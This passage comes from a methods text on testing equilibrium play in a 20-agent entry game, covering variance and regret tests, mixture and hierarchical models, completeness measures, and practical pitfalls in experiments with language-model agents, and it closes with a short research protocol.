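The table compares four groups of 20 agents, each playing the entry game for 100 rounds with a capacity of 8.5. In the first, every agent enters independently with the equilibrium probability of 0.395. In the second, the same eight agents always enter. The other two groups have correlated choices. In the shared-coin group, everyone sees a coin toss before each round and enters with probability 0.6 after heads and 0.2 after tails. In the shared-history group, everyone enters with probability 0.6 after a round with eight or fewer entrants and 0.2 after a round with more.

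| | Independent mixing | Sorting | Shared coin | Shared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Variance of the number of entrants | 4.8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Agents' entry rates over 100 rounds | about 95% between 0.30 and 0.49 | all 0 or 1 | about 95% between 0.30 and 0.50 | about 95% between 0.32 and 0.49 |
| Effect of the last total on an agent's entry | none | none | none | 0.6 after a quiet round, 0.2 after a crowded one |

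The average doesn't distinguish between the members of any pair. Even under independent mixing, a 100-round average typically varies by about 0.2 entrants by chance, which is as large as any difference in the top row.

The variance separates independent mixing from the other three groups. In 100 rounds of independent mixing, the estimated variance would nearly always be between 3.5 and 6.2. Entry rates separate sorting from all kinds of mixing but are nearly useless for detecting correlation. Only the effect of past rounds separates the shared coin from the shared history, and one agent's record is usually enough to see it. Over 100 rounds, chance could make an agent's entry rates after quiet and crowded rounds differ by up to about 0.2, but the true difference here is 0.4.

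The statistics have to be used together. Variance alone can't distinguish sorting from a rota, for example, but entry rates can.

Duffy and Hopkins's data contain examples of both kinds of mistake. In one of their groups of six, whose members saw only their own payoffs, an average of 1.65 players entered per round, with a standard deviation of 1.09. Six identical players entering independently at that average rate would produce the same standard deviation. But two of the six entered in only 3 and 7 per cent of rounds, and another entered in 56 per cent. Over 100 rounds, nearly all identical players would have entered between 19 and 36 per cent of the time.

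In another group, exactly two players entered in each of rounds 61 to 70, but they were not always the same two. In rounds 63 and 70, one player left the market as another entered. The constant total looks like sorting even though individuals were still switching.

Researchers also have to decide in advance which equilibrium they are testing. Duffy and Hopkins used a group's final ten rounds to decide which two players were the entrants, then measured the group's distance from that pure equilibrium throughout the session, including in those same ten rounds. Six players and two places allow 15 pure equilibria, so in the final ten rounds they compared play with the best-fitting of 15 pure equilibria but with only one symmetric mixed equilibrium. Choosing the target from earlier rounds would have been fairer. This problem doesn't affect their strongest evidence for sorting, which is long unbroken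 runs with the same two entrants.

### What each agent could gain by changing

Frequencies of play can be far from equilibrium even when agents lose almost nothing by not deviating, or close to equilibrium when some agents lose a lot. A payoff-based test therefore measures each agent's loss, for example as regret. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* argues that equilibrium theory should be judged by whether these losses are small, rather than by whether play looks like an equilibrium.

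Its main example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If everyone cared only about money, the proposer would offer about 5 cents. People often offer $5, but players lost an average of only $0.99 per game compared with a best response, so the theory failed by less than the offers suggest. Most of that loss came from proposers who misjudged the chance of refusal.

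This test can be too lenient. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* acknowledges that if a loss of $0.99 is small enough to count as equilibrium, a population where everyone offers 5 cents passes, and so does one where half the offers are $5. A small loss is good evidence for equilibrium only when few other patterns of behaviour would produce losses that small.

An average loss also doesn't show how losses are distributed among agents. Suppose that in the entry game seven agents always enter, ten never do, and three enter together every second round, so the number of entrants alternates between 7 and 10. The three only enter when the market is overcrowded, so each earns an average of 0.75r less per round than it would by staying out. The other 17 would gain nothing by switching to a different fixed action. The average loss over all 20 agents is 0.11r, but each agent would also lose 0.11r if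 all 20 entered independently 41 per cent of the time. The researcher should therefore report every agent's loss, or at least the largest ones.

Some apparent losses are due only to luck. Over 100 rounds, agents playing the symmetric equilibrium perfectly would seem in hindsight to have missed about 0.09r per round, because one of the two actions always turns out to have been better. A measured loss of 0.11r is therefore little evidence of a mistake. Splitting the data in half, as Foster did to estimate exploitability, removes this bias.

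The result also depends on which deviations the researcher considers. An agent in the shared-history group would gain about 0.8r per round by always staying out, and about 2.6r by entering only after crowded rounds, when most of the others stay away. If the others might punish a deviation, the researcher can measure what the agent would earn only by forcing it to deviate.

Researchers can also plot how often people choose an action against how much they would lose by choosing it. In a voting experiment that *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes, turnout matched Nash equilibrium closely, because extra votes by some people made voting less worthwhile for others. Individual voters often voted when they should have stayed at home, or the reverse, and did so more often when they had less to lose by it. Quantal response equilibrium described this individual behaviour very well. It also predicted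 roughly the same turnout as Nash, so the plot was needed to tell the two theories apart.

### Models with several kinds of agent

A researcher who finds that agents differ can use a mixture model instead of describing each agent separately. The model assumes that the population contains a few types, and estimates how each type behaves and how common it is. This is difficult because we need to know which agents belong to a type to estimate its behaviour, but we need to know how the types behave to assign agents to them.

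The usual solution, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the types. It calculates the probability that each agent belongs to each type, uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the types, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the current guess is that half the agents enter 40 per cent of the time and half enter 60 per cent. An agent that entered in 45 of 100 rounds is then 58 times as likely to belong to the first type as to the second. An agent that entered at the same rate over 20 rounds, 9 times, is only 2.25 times as likely, so short records leave most agents unclassified.

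*Combining Information from Multiple Participants* checks the method on 1,000 simulated reaction times, 30 per cent of which were expected to come from a fast process. The method estimated the fast share at 28 per cent and recovered the average times of both processes almost exactly. Adding types can always improve the fit, so researchers use a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The chapter cites a comparison in which the Bayesian information criterion was best at choosing the number of types.

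To test whether an equilibrium describes individual agents or only the population, the model must assign each agent one type for all its choices. If it assigned a type to each choice separately, the same agent could be an "always enter" type in one round and a "never enter" type in the next, and the model would fit sorting and independent mixing equally well.

Hierarchical models work well when agents differ by degree. Each agent has its own parameter, and the model estimates the average and spread of these parameters across the population. It also moves uncertain individual estimates towards the average. Suppose entry rates average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard hierarchical model would estimate a rate of 0.49 for an agent that entered in 7 of 10 rounds, and 0.64 for one that entered in 70 of 100. If the estimated spread is close to zero, the agents may all be using the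 same strategy. A single-peaked distribution would describe a sorted group poorly, though, and a mixture model would fit better.

A model that allows for only some of the differences between individuals can still limit a conclusion. Duffy and Hopkins modelled each player's decision to enter, giving players different baseline rates but the same response to payoffs. Players who could work out what entering would have paid responded to those missed payoffs, while players who saw only their own results responded to what they had earned. But the analysis excluded people who entered in under 5 or over 95 per cent of rounds, at least four of the 18 in each condition. The results therefore describe players who kept switching between entering and staying out, and are little evidence about those who had settled on one or the other.

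### Predicting new choices

The data a researcher holds back when testing a model determines which claim the test supports. To test a model of the population, the researcher can hold back some agents and predict their choices from those of the others. To test whether each agent's rule carries over to other games, the researcher can hold back some games and predict what the same agents do in them. Georganas, Healy and Weber's level-k estimates failed the second test.

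Even a good prediction needs something to compare it with, because some behaviour is too random to predict well. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, defined a theory's completeness as the share of the possible improvement in prediction that it achieves:

completeness = (naive error - theory's error) / (naive error - lowest possible error).

The naive error comes from a simple rule, such as guessing that every action is equally likely. To estimate the lowest possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues use what people usually did in each situation in one part of the data to predict the rest. This works only with many observations of each situation. They found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95 per cent complete, even though its errors were large. The best model they tried of how people produce random sequences was only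 24 per cent complete. This is relevant to mixed strategies because it means that people's attempts to be random contain much predictable structure that the models miss.

Completeness depends heavily on what information the predictor may use. In a sorted entry game where eight of 20 agents always enter, suppose the theory is the symmetric equilibrium, which predicts that each agent enters with probability 0.395, while the naive rule predicts 0.5. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the choice (1 for entering, 0 for staying out).

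| Information available to the best predictor | Naive error | Equilibrium's error | Lowest possible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game only | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 99.7% |
| The game and which agent is choosing | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0 | 4% |

The equilibrium captures nearly everything that could be predicted without knowing who was choosing, but almost nothing about the individuals. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports just the first shows only that the theory works for the population.

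Published machine-learning benchmarks for games mostly concern the first row. In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang compared standard models of how people play unfamiliar matrix games with machine-learning predictors trained on the same data. Fudenberg and colleagues later found that the same model's completeness varied with the games in the experiment. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic models were nearly complete in several studies. So there is no general figure for how much existing theories of games miss, and a high score on one set of games may not carry over to another. A high score for predictions based on the game alone also doesn't show that the theory describes any particular player.

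Restrictiveness, unlike completeness, penalises a theory for being able to fit anything. It measures how poorly a model fits artificial data drawn from a set of conceivable behaviours (*Theory as data compression*, 2026). Suppose we invent groups of 20 agents whose entry rates are random numbers between 0 and 1. A model that gives everyone the same rate, chosen to fit each group, leaves about 95 per cent of the naive rule's error, so its restrictiveness is about 95 per cent. A model that gives each agent its own rate fits every group perfectly and has a restrictiveness of zero. Quantal response equilibrium with an unrestricted error distribution also has a restrictiveness close to zero when tested on one game. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting both completeness and restrictiveness, since a restrictive model is not much use if it fails to predict.

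*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) adapts both measures to distinguish the individual level from the population level. A range of parameter values can mean that we are unsure about one representative agent, or that agents really differ. In the first case, Einsiedler scores how close each possible value comes to the best prediction. In the second, the theory has to predict the whole distribution of people's answers. When applied to how people value lotteries, the second test revealed that two of the three theories, including expected utility, could not produce as much variation as people showed. The data came from individual decisions, not games, but the same test could be used on entry rates or bids.

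### Experiments that AI agents make possible

An experimenter can give a language model the same history 200 times and estimate its probability of entering at that point to within about 7 percentage points. This works because the model's state is mostly the text it is given, whereas a person would remember the earlier trials. If the agent keeps notes or uses tools, the experimenter also has to restore those before each trial. Repeating the test with different histories distinguishes an agent that enters 40 per cent of the time after every history from one that always enters after some histories and never after others, even if both have the same entry rate over a long session.

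With open-weight models, the experimenter can read the probability of each action directly. This works well when the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first may put almost all the probability on one action by the time it answers, but that action can differ between attempts, so the experimenter has to average over many attempts. The probabilities also depend on the temperature setting. With two options, halving the temperature turns a 40 per cent chance of entering into 31 per cent. Qian couldn't set the temperature because the model's provider didn't allow it.

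An experimenter can also replace one agent and keep everything else the same. If the other agents repeat their recorded choices, the change in payoff is the usual measure of the gain from deviating. If they can respond, the experiment shows what the replacement would actually earn. The same method tests for an equilibrium among deployers if the replacements are the other prompts and models that the agent's deployer could have chosen.

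The last design varies how many agents share a model. Suppose copies of one model respond to something they all see, as in the shared-coin group, while the other agents each enter independently 40 per cent of the time.

| Copies of the shared model among 20 agents | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Variance of the number of entrants | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 20 |

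A hundred rounds would easily distinguish ten copies from one, but not five from one. Measuring only small groups of copies could therefore make the correlation seem harmless. The experiment should also include groups of copies of other models, because a change in variance might otherwise be due to one model's peculiarities.

### Where such experiments go wrong

A result from one prompt may not hold for another. Gemma 4's tendency to choose the first action listed would look like a strategy if every prompt used the same order. Experimenters should therefore vary the order, labels and wording, and report the results for each version before averaging them.

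Training data also contains many discussions of famous games. If a model cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or answers that matching pennies calls for a coin toss, the response might come from a textbook. A better test changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, and sets the game in an unfamiliar story. Published test games may end up in the training data of later models, so a benchmark needs a supply of new ones.

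Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name that users see. An experimenter can keep a fixed set of histories, sample the agent's response to each before and after an update, and check whether the probabilities have changed. Qian stored every reply so that others could repeat the analysis exactly, at no cost. Replaying them is a good check on the analysis, but it doesn't provide new observations or show how the current model behaves.

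Counting copies as independent observations is probably the easiest mistake to make, because samples take so little effort to collect. Suppose an experimenter collects 50 replies to each of ten prompts, and any two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating behaviour across prompts in general, the 500 replies give about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they give only as much as ten. The experimenter would get a better estimate by adding prompts, since more replies per prompt would barely help.

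Agents that play together aren't independent either. Twenty agents playing together for 100 rounds produce 2,000 choices but only one independent observation of a group. Duffy and Hopkins compared whole sessions for this reason. On average, fewer players entered when they saw only their own payoffs than when they also knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. With three sessions in each condition, a one-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even though the sessions contain thousands of choices.

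Software faults can also look like behaviour. In Qian's first attempt at a betting market, only 36 per cent of replies were usable, because the agents often ran out of space before stating their bets. The program replaced the missing bets with even bets on every outcome, and these caused the changes in wealth. Qian caught the problem with checks set in advance, and every reply in the rerun was usable.

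### A short protocol

1. State the claim, the model version, the prompts and the result that would count against the claim before collecting data.
2. Run several separate groups at several capacities. In some of them, raise the payoff for staying out without changing the capacity, to test for the rule "enter with probability c/N".
3. Record every agent's choice in every round, and resample some agents from the same histories.
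4. Hold back some agents and some games for testing.
5. Compare the results with the claims below.

| Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Average entry follows the equilibrium when capacity and payoffs change, but the variance doesn't match | Equilibrium predicts the population's average only |
| The average and variance both match, but agents' entry rates differ more than chance allows | Equilibrium predicts the population's totals, but not its members |
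| Entry rates match, resampled choices don't depend on the history, agents choose independently of each other, and none has a clear gain from deviating | Each agent plays the symmetric mixed equilibrium |
| The same agents enter in every round, and none could gain by switching | Each agent plays its part in a pure equilibrium |
| A rule estimated for each agent predicts that agent's choices in new games better than equilibrium does | The decision rule describes the individual |
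| Agents could gain by deviating, but no deployer could gain by switching to another available prompt or model | The equilibrium is among the deployers |
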